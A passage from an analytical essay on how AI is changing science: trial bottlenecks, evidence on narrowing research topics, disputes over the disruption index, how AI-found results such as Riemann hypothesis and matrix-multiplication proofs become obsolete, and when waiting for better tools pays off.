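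Weather forecasting also has a limit that scientists can estimate in advance. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until they overwhelm the forecast, which probably limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks ahead. Gains should therefore shrink as forecasts approach that limit, even if AI models keep improving.

### Whether AI can shorten the waits

AI might also speed up the slow stages, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a large trial. If so, more effective drugs would need less testing.

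Statistics support part of this argument. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so if a drug worked twice as well, a trial could need 80 patients instead of 320. But a smaller trial would reveal less about side effects. If none of the n patients taking a drug has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With half the patients taking the drug, that limit rises from 1.9% in a trial of 320 to 7.5% in a trial of 80. A better drug also doesn't shorten a 52-week trial unless the regulator accepts an earlier measurement.

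The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that approval can be much faster. The first reached the American public 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies ran stages in parallel, governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and infections were so common that the trials produced answers quickly. Much of the usual delay therefore comes from funding and scheduling, although conditions are rarely this favourable for other diseases.

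Automated laboratories can shorten experiments, but the A-Lab's results show why the analysis has to keep up. If robots make samples ten times faster but experts identify them at the old speed, the delay moves from making samples to identifying them. Matt Pines, chief executive of Physical Superintelligence, says in the UA.News report that conclusions in physics, unlike those in mathematics, need experiments, so the company is working on how to confirm its computed results as efficiently as possible.

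Simulation could replace some experiments. It works best where people have compared its predictions with many real outcomes, as they do with weather every day. Drug trials provide far fewer outcomes to learn from. Insilico uses software called inClinico to predict trial outcomes, which may help the company choose which trials to run, but the regulator still wants to see results in patients.

The next table extends the example of the 12-year drug, assuming 4 years of design, 7 of trials and 1 of approval.

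| What AI speeds up | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design 10-fold | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| Design 10-fold and trials 2-fold | 4.9 years | 2.4 |
| Design 10-fold, trials and approval 4-fold | 2.4 years | 5 |

Doubling the speed of trials saves 3.5 years, almost as much as the tenfold improvement in design. Speeding up the whole process tenfold would mean finishing it in about 14 months, close to the pace of the COVID-19 vaccines. The argument that AI will remove the waits is therefore plausible for a twofold or threefold speed-up but much weaker for a tenfold one, which would also require regulators to change what they accept as proof.

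### What a stall would look like in each field

Published papers are the easiest output to count but one of the least reliable signs of progress. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which AI use was associated with increases in output of 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the researcher's background. They conclude that there is good evidence of gains for individuals, but not of faster progress by science as a whole. AI also adds to the work of checking papers. They cite an audit of medical papers that found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one per 2,828 in 2023.

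Counts of finished products, by contrast, lag behind research. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, one approved in 2030 was started in about 2018, so a flat number of approvals that year would be weak evidence about the AI of 2026. A test for a stall should therefore track each stage separately and allow for its usual delay.

| Field | Where results mostly wait now | What a stall would look like |
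|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | For people to understand them | AI solves almost none of a fixed list of important open problems for a year or more, despite continued attempts |
| Medicine | In Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials | AI-designed drugs keep entering trials, but hardly any gain approval in the five years after the first Phase 3 results |
| Materials | For experts to identify them and find a use | Lists of predicted compounds keep growing, but hardly any new compound enters production over five years |
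| Weather | Hardly anywhere | Average errors at three and five days stay the same for several seasons |

A list of open problems can saturate just as a benchmark can. Mathematicians would therefore need to add harder problems before the old ones ran out, and track the results for the two sets separately.

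## Checking whether AI narrows the range of research

Tests that track results can't show whether researchers are using up the ideas they will need for future results. If success with AI draws researchers to the same methods, a field could look healthy for years and then run short of new directions. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues claim to have measured this in computer science.

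The argument assumes that most new ideas combine old ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs and 80 can form 3,160, so losing a fifth of the ideas removes more than a third of the pairs. The growth equation leaves out this effect because it includes the number of researchers but not how many different things they try.

### Births and deaths of ideas

Lu and colleagues used 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated how unevenly each year's papers were spread over the keywords. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a few get nearly all of it. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) appeared, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. An invented field with four topics and 100 papers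 shows how large that change is:

| Papers on each topic | A | B | C | D | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 20 | 28 | 42 | 0.26 |
| After | 8 | 15 | 30 | 47 | 0.33 |

The largest topic gains five papers and no topic disappears.

Researchers also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues assigned each author in each year to AI, systems or theory, whichever accounted for most of the author's papers. Of 918,862 changes of field, 53.81% ended in AI. The other 46.19% include all moves out of AI, so AI had a net gain of at least 70,000 moves over 36 years. The AI category is broad enough to include work on QR codes. The paper describes the typical migrant as mid-career, but the probability of moving peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication.

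To track ideas over time, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. An idea is born when its noun first becomes stable, dies after three consecutive years when it isn't, and revives if the noun becomes stable again. The active stock is all the ideas born so far that aren't currently dead.

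Births jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer, but fell back each time. After each breakthrough, the active stock followed an S-curve to a higher ceiling, then dropped below it, slightly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the stock has begun to bend downwards before reaching a new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues say they need more years of data to be sure.

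They found a similar cycle in structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. New ideas surged as cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, became precise enough to show near-atomic detail. The surge was already fading when the journal *Nature Methods* named the technique its method of the year in late 2015. A smaller surge began in late 2018 with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Cryo-electron microscopy came mostly from academic laboratories, which suggests that corporate money doesn't cause the cycle. AlphaFold also revived many nearly dormant ideas by supplying structures that experiments had failed to determine, and the number of new ideas rose again from 2024, so the field seems to be renewing itself rather than running out of ideas.

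### Weaknesses in the case for exhaustion

The curve fits are the weakest part. Each cycle's curve has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has about six yearly values. A curve that flexible can match almost any short series. The curve's final section can only bend downwards, so the fit can't reveal a late recovery.

Incomplete data could produce some of the latest decline. Suppose 12 papers a year use a noun in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but a catalogue downloaded in December 2025 has so far recorded only 8 of the 2025 papers. The noun then fails the test for 2024, although its use hasn't changed. The fixed threshold of ten papers is also a problem, because more nouns pass it as the literature grows.

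Nouns are also a rough measure of ideas. Lu and colleagues got the same pattern with phrases and with different software, so the result doesn't depend on how they extracted the words. But the measure can miss a better way to train a model if it needs no new word, and it counts a fashionable product name as an idea. It also misses the many methods that AI companies keep out of papers.

Fewer new words need not mean less progress. Reasoning models appeared after the supposedly severe exhaustion that followed the Transformer, and Epoch AI's capability index began rising roughly twice as fast. Lu and colleagues could fairly answer that reasoning models extend the Transformer, and that their warning is about whatever replaces it. But then nobody can test the warning until progress with Transformers slows. The evidence that attention has narrowed is much stronger. The Gini coefficient still rises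 when the number of keywords is changed, and growth in the number of papers can't easily explain the rise, because the field also grew for decades before 2017 without becoming more concentrated.

### Scientists who use AI

The most widely quoted evidence from other sciences comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted. They searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for signs of AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't, but the range of topics was 4.63% smaller.

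The first two figures reflect who adopts AI more than what it does for them. Hao and colleagues count scientists as users if they have published at least one AI paper, so prolific scientists are more likely to be counted. If AI papers were distributed at random at their overall rate of 0.75%, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers a 20% chance. The paper's supplement has a fairer comparison, between scientists with similar early careers, some of whom took up AI in their third year. By the tenth year, the users published 9.61% more papers and received 24.45% more citations.

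To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, then measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

The study compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science covers 4.63% fewer topics than it used to. Adding a small, narrow group of papers to a large, varied one doesn't move the farthest paper. The whole range shrinks only if scientists drop other work to use AI, which the study did not measure directly.

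AI papers do cluster, though. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) classified 227 million works by a different method and also found that AI-based research was more concentrated in a few topics than other research. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was most common where data were plentiful, with the correlation rising from 0.24 in the early machine-learning period to 0.43 in the era of large models. Earlier citations and funding explained almost none of the pattern.

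They also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs, and a drop of that size would be like going from 9 linked pairs to 7. Less contact between research groups makes it easier for two of them to do the same work without noticing.

It is much less clear whether the clustering does harm. Across 252 subfields, breadth had almost no correlation with citations or with a measure of disruption. Most of the AI studied was older pattern-recognition software, and the results for generative AI are preliminary. An agent that proposes its own hypotheses might either widen or narrow the range of research.

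### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. A disruptive paper makes earlier work on its subject unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on. The usual index is

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. With F = 40, B = 10 and R = 50, D is 0.3.

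If a database has lost a paper's reference list, B and R are zero and the paper scores 1, the maximum. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that such errors, which are most common in older records, produced the reported decline. In its sample of papers and patents recorded as having no references, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents actually had some.

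Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remained after they controlled for such records and compared the real citation network with randomly rewired copies. They added that papers with the maximum score made up only 4.3% of their original data, a far smaller share than in the critics' data. The controls are a good answer, but the small percentage isn't, because a few extreme scores can change an average substantially. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), removing less than 2.5% of the observations lowered one group's average from 0.018 to −0.007 and reversed a published finding about review articles. A score of 1 for 2.5% of papers adds 0.025 to an average, which is the full size of that drop.

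Longer reference lists cause a separate problem, which *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes. If the paper with a D of 0.3 had cited more sources, and 200 further papers cited those sources but not the paper itself, D would fall to 0.1 even though citations to the paper had not changed. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) found that the length of the reference list accounts for far more of the variation in the index than team size does.

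Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that the index measures disruption. In data behind a recent *Science* article, Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the highest shares of disruptive papers, while China had 26.9%. They suggest that the index partly reflects the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline in disruptiveness, including some that used the text of patents or the similarity of cars and mobile phones instead of citations. The list isn't a neutral sample, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among the paper's authors and the search was mainly for papers that cited four works on the index. One study on the list may reconcile the two sides. It found that the share of papers with a positive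 score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, the world now publishes far more papers for each highly disruptive one, which fits the evidence that ideas get harder to find.

Little of this bears on AI. According to Wu and colleagues, the steepest fall in disruption came between 1945 and 1990, before AI could have caused it. They list one study that found rising disruption in AI research after 2014, and another that found falling disruption in AI patents.

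### How AI could connect distant fields

AI might instead widen research by helping people use ideas from fields they don't know. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared about 700,000 papers that used AI with 430,000 that didn't. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the AI papers were to be novel in each of two ways.

| | All AI papers | Existing AI tool applied | AI adapted to the problem |
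|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 10% for unusual combinations of sources | 16.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 |
| Introduced a term that others reused | 5.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based papers cite computer science more often than other papers do, but cite other outside fields no more often. A biology paper that cites both biology and machine-learning journals has an unusual combination of sources, but thousands of other papers may be combining the same two fields. The second row suggests that scientists find more new concepts when they rebuild the AI for their own problem than when they use it unmodified.

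*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026; first version April, revised October) models when companies would use AI to combine more distant ideas. Each company chooses how different the ideas it combines will be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more knowledge. AI helps with all combinations, but most with distant ones. The table applies the model's baseline formula to two distances, before any adjustment for competition.

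| Share of research tasks automated | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 company-years at distance 1 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Successes per 100 company-years at distance 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

On its own, this would push companies towards bolder projects. But a company profits from an innovation only until a rival replaces it, and AI helps rivals too. With a 5% discount rate, an innovation is worth about 6.7 years of profit if the chance of replacement is 10% a year, but only 1.8 years if it is 50%. Bold innovations also open up more opportunities for rivals, so they are replaced sooner. Past some level of automation, companies therefore choose safer combinations.

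Safer research can still produce faster growth if there is enough of it. One innovation a year that adds 10% to knowledge gives logarithmic growth of 9.5% a year. Two that add 6% each give 11.7%, but two that add 4% each give only 7.8%. In the baseline simulation, the distance between combined ideas peaks when AI does about 80% of the tasks, and growth keeps rising after that. With other settings, distance peaks at about 25% automation, and growth slows once automation passes about 70%.

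Those percentages depend on parameters that Bazzichi and colleagues chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that research can narrow without a shortage of ideas, because bold work stops being profitable. Grants or longer patent protection could reverse that kind of narrowing, which would be harder to do if the ideas themselves had been lost. The model fits companies better than universities, where a discoverer keeps the credit after someone else improves on the result.

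Other work suggests that AI can widen the range of research. Bazzichi and colleagues describe work by Joshua Gans in which weak AI favours safe research and only very capable AI favours novel research. They also cite a study of AlphaFold by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, which found that basic research shifted towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. AI widened the search there, rather than clustering it as Hao and colleagues found, because it supplied data where data had been scarce.

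Relying on similar models could still narrow research everywhere. Castellacci and colleagues cite tests in chemistry and physics in which the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8. Researchers who switch to another company's model may therefore get the same blind spots.

### What a funder could watch

Funders see proposals years before the resulting papers appear, so proposals are the best place to look for early signs of narrowing. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals and awards at the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. Those that showed more use of language models were closer in meaning to what the same agency had funded the year before. Style probably doesn't explain this, because having a language model rewrite the abstracts hardly changed their average distinctiveness. However, the study ranks proposals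 within each year, so it can't show whether all proposals are becoming more alike. To check that, a funder has to track the actual distances in meaning between proposals and earlier awards from year to year.

The warning levels below are suggestions, since nobody has yet shown how much narrowing a field can bear.

| Indicator | Reading that would count as a warning | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
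| Share of awards in the five largest topics | Rises three years in a row by more than chance would explain | The funder changed its priorities or its topic labels |
| Average distance of proposals from the previous year's awards | Falls three years in a row, most among applicants who use AI heavily | Narrow calls for proposals attract similar applications |
| New terms per 1,000 papers that other authors reuse within three years | Falls for three complete sets of papers | New words may not be new ideas |
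| Funded groups working on alternatives to the leading method | A serious alternative loses its last group | Companies may be pursuing it in secret |
| Progress on a fixed set of problems per dollar spent | Slows while at least two of the other indicators get worse | The field may have used up a one-off gain |

If only the first four get worse, the field may be making good use of a method that works. The case for acting is much stronger if progress also slows. But keeping one group working on each serious alternative takes few resources and needn't wait for a slowdown.

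Small funders should pool their data, because each makes too few awards to measure a modest change reliably. If a funder makes 1,000 awards a year and the share going to the five largest topics rises from 30% to 36%, the uncertainty in that change is about 4 percentage points either way, so the rise is probably real. At 100 awards a year, the uncertainty is about 13 points either way, so the same rise could easily be due to chance.

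Changes to peer review can also narrow research by accident. Several AI conferences now require authors to review in proportion to the number of papers they submit. Lu and colleagues simulated this with 100 scientists, 5 of whom submit ten times as many papers as the others. Without the rule, those 5 provide 5% of the available reviewing capacity. With a moderate version of the rule, they provide about 31%, and the accepted papers match their tastes more closely. The simulation weights reviewers' tastes far more heavily than paper quality, so it shows only that the effect is possible. A funder could avoid the risk by capping how many proposals any one person reviews.

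## Judging which results will last

Even a funder who supports several lines of research has to guess which results people will still need in ten years. AI has made this harder, because a correct and important result can now fall out of use within a few weeks.

### How a correct result loses its use

A result must still be correct to count as obsolete. A proof withdrawn because of a wrong sign, for example, was never a result. Machine-checked AI proofs have a good record of correctness. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though people had retracted several without one.

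A correct result can stop being useful because a better result replaces it or because a general model takes over the work of a special-purpose tool. The question it answers can also stop mattering. For example, METR's early-2025 trial of AI coding tools still describes those tools accurately, but few developers use them now. Finally, people may stop paying attention to a result even though nothing better has replaced it. This is the easiest loss to reverse, since someone can pick up a forgotten theorem decades later.

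### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If it is true, the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October AI had proved that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that they are all on the line, which is the Riemann hypothesis. In estimates of the number of primes up to 10²⁴, the October result allows an error of about 10²¹ and the Riemann hypothesis only about 10¹², ignoring logarithms and constants. The two earlier theorems are still true, but nobody needs them for the zeta function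 any more, though their methods might still help with related functions.

The theorem itself will last. According to a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, printed in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), two of the programs that accepted its proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

The first version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, was out of date after five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), who records the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the shorter version proves the same five theorems and passes every test.

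Shortening the proof took mathematical work. Volunteers had tried deleting unused code, but that removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Only 6.6% of the original was the final argument. The rest built tools that the argument needed, many of them missing from Lean's library. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer.

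More versions are coming. Rubinstein has a 265-page draft guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December Holtz (2026) posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a short derivation that leaves one arithmetic bound to be filled in. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the company Axiom Math announced a version that extends the method to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems and assumes three outside theorems.

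Mathematicians were replacing proofs long before AI. They proved the prime number theorem in 1896, found an elementary proof in 1949 and a very short one in 1980. The theorem survived each change, and so did some of the ideas. Proofs are now replaced faster, and anyone who planned to spend a year tidying up the 17-million-line version would have wasted most of that year.

### Records for multiplying matrices

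Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice, first to the 4×4 matrices split into 2×2 blocks and then to the blocks themselves, reduces the 4×4 case to 49.

In October 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. It also set a record of 96 for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic, which Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two researchers in Austria, reduced to 95 within a week. For ordinary numbers, Strassen's 49 for 4×4 matrices stood until May 2025, when DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that uses complex numbers. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*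 (2025) removed the need for complex numbers.

| Date | Matrices | Multiplications | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 4×4 | 49 | Any |
| October 2022 (AlphaTensor) | 4×4 | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| October 2022 (AlphaTensor) | 5×5 | 96 | Modulo 2 |
| October 2022 (Kauers and Moosbauer) | 5×5 | 95 | Modulo 2 |
| May 2025 (AlphaEvolve) | 4×4 | 48 | Complex |
| June 2025 | 4×4 | 48 | Any system in which one can halve |

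The small saving from going from 49 to 48 multiplications compounds when the method is applied repeatedly. Using it ten times over, on matrices with about a million rows, saves 19% of the multiplications. Later papers kept the count of 48 and improved the method in other ways. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) reduced rounding errors, and in September *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the additions and other quick steps to 204. AlphaEvolve's count still stands, but someone using the method would now choose a later version.

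Theorists care more about very large matrices. They study the exponent ω, the smallest power such that multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^ω operations. Maier (2026) gives the dates in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of work had lowered the best upper bound on ω to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's models lowered it to below 2.258 in late September 2026, and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November they proved that ω is exactly 9/4, so the October bound cannot be improved.

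The October proof, however, already has alternatives. It showed that fast enough algorithms exist but did not provide one. By the end of the month, Pass (2026) had constructed one with more elementary methods in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

The search for better ways to multiply small matrices can continue after ω is settled. The November theorem guarantees only that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which means at least 12 for 4×4 matrices. The best known method uses 48, so much better methods may exist.

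*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two improvements in computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about N log N steps for N measurements. On 6 October OpenAI lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to a number beginning 0.999999, an improvement too small to notice at any practical size. Seven weeks later it proved that the right power is 1/2, which would mean about 4.5 times fewer steps for a million measurements, ignoring constants. The second result should last far longer than the first because it includes a matching lower bound.

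### Special-purpose tools and the Bitter Lesson

The matrix records also came from increasingly general systems. AlphaTensor learned a single game in which each move was a step in a multiplication method. AlphaEvolve uses language models to write and improve programs of many kinds. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, OpenAI credits the 2026 papers to an unnamed internal model. OpenAI's models have also produced hundreds of results in unrelated areas.

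Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted this kind of succession in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods, which improve as computing power grows, eventually beat methods with human expertise built in. Chess programs that searched many moves beat programs designed around what grandmasters know, and the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps immediately but by a fixed amount, while general methods keep improving as computing power gets cheaper.

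If that is right, we can estimate how long a specialised tool's lead will last. Suppose its built-in knowledge gives the same advantage as 100 times more computing power. If the effective computing power behind general models grows 4-fold a year, they catch up in ln 100/ln 4, or 3.3 years. If growth slows to 2-fold a year, they need 6.6 years, so a slowdown in AI would make specialised tools last longer.

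Protein structure prediction offers mixed evidence on whether expert knowledge built into a model will last. AlphaFold 2 (2020) contained a lot of this knowledge, including a component that accounted for the geometry of rotations. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced that component with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, and could also handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) used mostly standard Transformer layers. However, ESMFold, a 2022 system that used a protein language model in place of some of the expert knowledge, was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on many proteins.

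AlphaFold 2's design may be becoming obsolete, but its predictions also helped train the newer systems. ESMFold's training data included about 12 million structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, and SimpleFold's included millions of predicted structures too.

The Bitter Lesson is also easy to apply too broadly. AlphaFold 3 is more general than AlphaFold 2, but it is still a tool for molecules, and the best hurricane model is still a weather model. People designed Lean's rules by hand, and Lean has become more valuable as general models improve, because those models produce so much that needs checking. The lesson applies best to the part of a system that searches for answers, and data and reliable tests tend to last longer than that part.

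### Lost questions and lost attention

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture says that the permanent of a matrix, whose formula is that of the determinant with every minus sign turned into a plus, is not easy to compute with additions and multiplications, although the determinant is. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley had aimed at a closely related question. The programme's methods are as sound as before, but it has lost one of its main goals. Proving stronger lower bounds could be a new one, because those in the new proofs are still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method for computing the permanent.

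The Unique Games Conjecture, one of the results OpenAI released in October, mattered mostly for its consequences. But OpenAI also proved the main applications directly. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz's observation that those proofs bypass the conjecture, so its best-known consequences no longer depend on it.

Results that rest on an unproved assumption are especially vulnerable. Hundreds of papers show that some problem has no fast algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026. The papers' reasoning is still valid, but it no longer shows whether those problems are hard. Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional when it was proved.

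Sometimes a result loses attention but still holds. In November Yupan Liu posted an AI-assisted proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE. QIP(2) is the set of problems whose answers a quantum computer can verify by exchanging two messages with a powerful but untrustworthy prover. PSPACE is the set of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers already knew that three messages were enough to cover PSPACE, and Liu showed that two are enough.

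Aaronson thought the theorem would have been one of the top results in its field as recently as 2025, yet days after it appeared he had to remind himself that it had happened. Nothing had replaced it, and the question it addressed was as interesting as before. One expert's memory during an extraordinary week is weak evidence of how long a theorem will matter. A better test is whether papers in 2028 use it.

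Crowding can also hide a real advance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September, but Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced it on the same day as the Riemann proof, and hardly anyone noticed.

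### Whether to wait for better tools

If tools improve this quickly, it can make sense to delay a project. Gottbrath and colleagues made this calculation half-seriously for astronomers running long computer simulations in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). Kennedy applied similar reasoning to spacecraft in *Interstellar Travel* (2006), since a faster ship that leaves later might overtake the first one.

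Suppose a project would take T months with today's tools, and the speed of the tools doubles every D months. If the researcher waits t months and then does all the work with the tools available at that point, the total time is

t + T·2^(−t/D).

Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as it shortens the work by more than a month. The best wait is therefore where the derivative is zero:

t = D·log₂(T ln 2/D).

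If a project would take 36 months when started now and the doubling time is 12 months, it finishes soonest if it starts after a wait of 12.7 months. The work then takes 17.3 months, for a total of 30. A project that would take less than D/ln 2 months, where D is the doubling time in months, finishes soonest if it starts at once. In this case, that threshold is 17.3 months.

| Work with today's tools (months) | 12 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 120 |
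|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best wait (months) | 0 | 5.7 | 12.7 | 21.5 | 33.5 |
| Total (months) | 12 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

The formula assumes that the researcher can't change tools after starting, which is true of a spacecraft but rarely of research. If the same researcher starts now and upgrades once a year, they complete 12 months' worth of the work in the first year and 24 months' worth in the second. The project is then done in 24 months, six months sooner than with the best wait.

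Early results can also be worth having. Suppose the project consists of 36 results, each useful as soon as it is done. Someone who starts now and never upgrades finishes six months later than someone who waits. But by month 36, the results of the person who started now have been in use for a combined 630 months, compared with about 520 for the person who waited.

The formula also leaves out what people learn by working. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In 2026 Claude did it in 11 days, according to Anthropic. The opening part of Claude's proof followed the community's blueprint, and Anthropic credits that project and an older one with 106 files that Claude adapted. If everyone had waited for better AI, Claude would have had less to build on. Kennedy called a related danger the incentive trap,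 in which people wait for better technology and so nobody develops it.

Waiting also carries the risk that the doubling will stop. If the tools stop improving the day the researcher decides to wait 12.7 months, those months are lost. If the doubling continues, waiting saves 6 months. Assuming these are the only two possibilities and the researcher doesn't upgrade tools during the project, waiting saves time on average only if the chance of continued doubling is above 68%. T includes only the work that AI speeds up. If a fixed-length clinical trial takes 24 of the 36 months, the remaining 12 are too few for any wait to save time.

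Competing with a rival that has better tools is a different problem. One programmer, using a single agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan, had finished about 70% of a shorter Riemann proof when Anthropic published its own. Waiting wouldn't have helped, but choosing a project the company was unlikely to take on might have.

### Questions to ask about a new result

None of these questions is decisive, but several bad answers together suggest that a result will be short-lived.

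- Can anyone improve on it? A record can fall next week, while a record with a matching lower bound can't.
- What does it assume? A finding about one version of a model expires with that version, and a theorem that depends on a conjecture can become useless if the conjecture fails.
- Would anyone want it if the larger problem were already solved? If it is only a step towards something else, a direct route may bypass it.
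- If it is a tool, how much extra computing power is its built-in knowledge worth, and how fast are general models gaining?
- What would be left if the tool disappeared? Measurements, failed attempts and good tests can be useful to whatever comes next.
- Has anyone outside the original team built on it? Citations in the first month mostly measure attention, so it is better to look for work that would fail without the result.
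- What would it cost to produce again in two years? If the answer is almost nothing, the result has to earn its cost before then.

Suppose a battery laboratory must choose between tuning a model to its 200 design problems and measuring 500 electrolytes, then publishing the failures along with the successes. The tuned model might be the better choice if the laboratory needs a new battery this year. Over ten years the measurements look much safer, because every later model, including the tuned model's replacement, could learn from them.

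## Comparing forecasts and finding why they differ

How long a tool or a result stays useful depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasts of that differ by more than a decade. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between two forecasters who had seen much the same public evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything, in 2027. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, meaning Erdil thinks it is as likely to come before then as after.

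### The parts of a forecast

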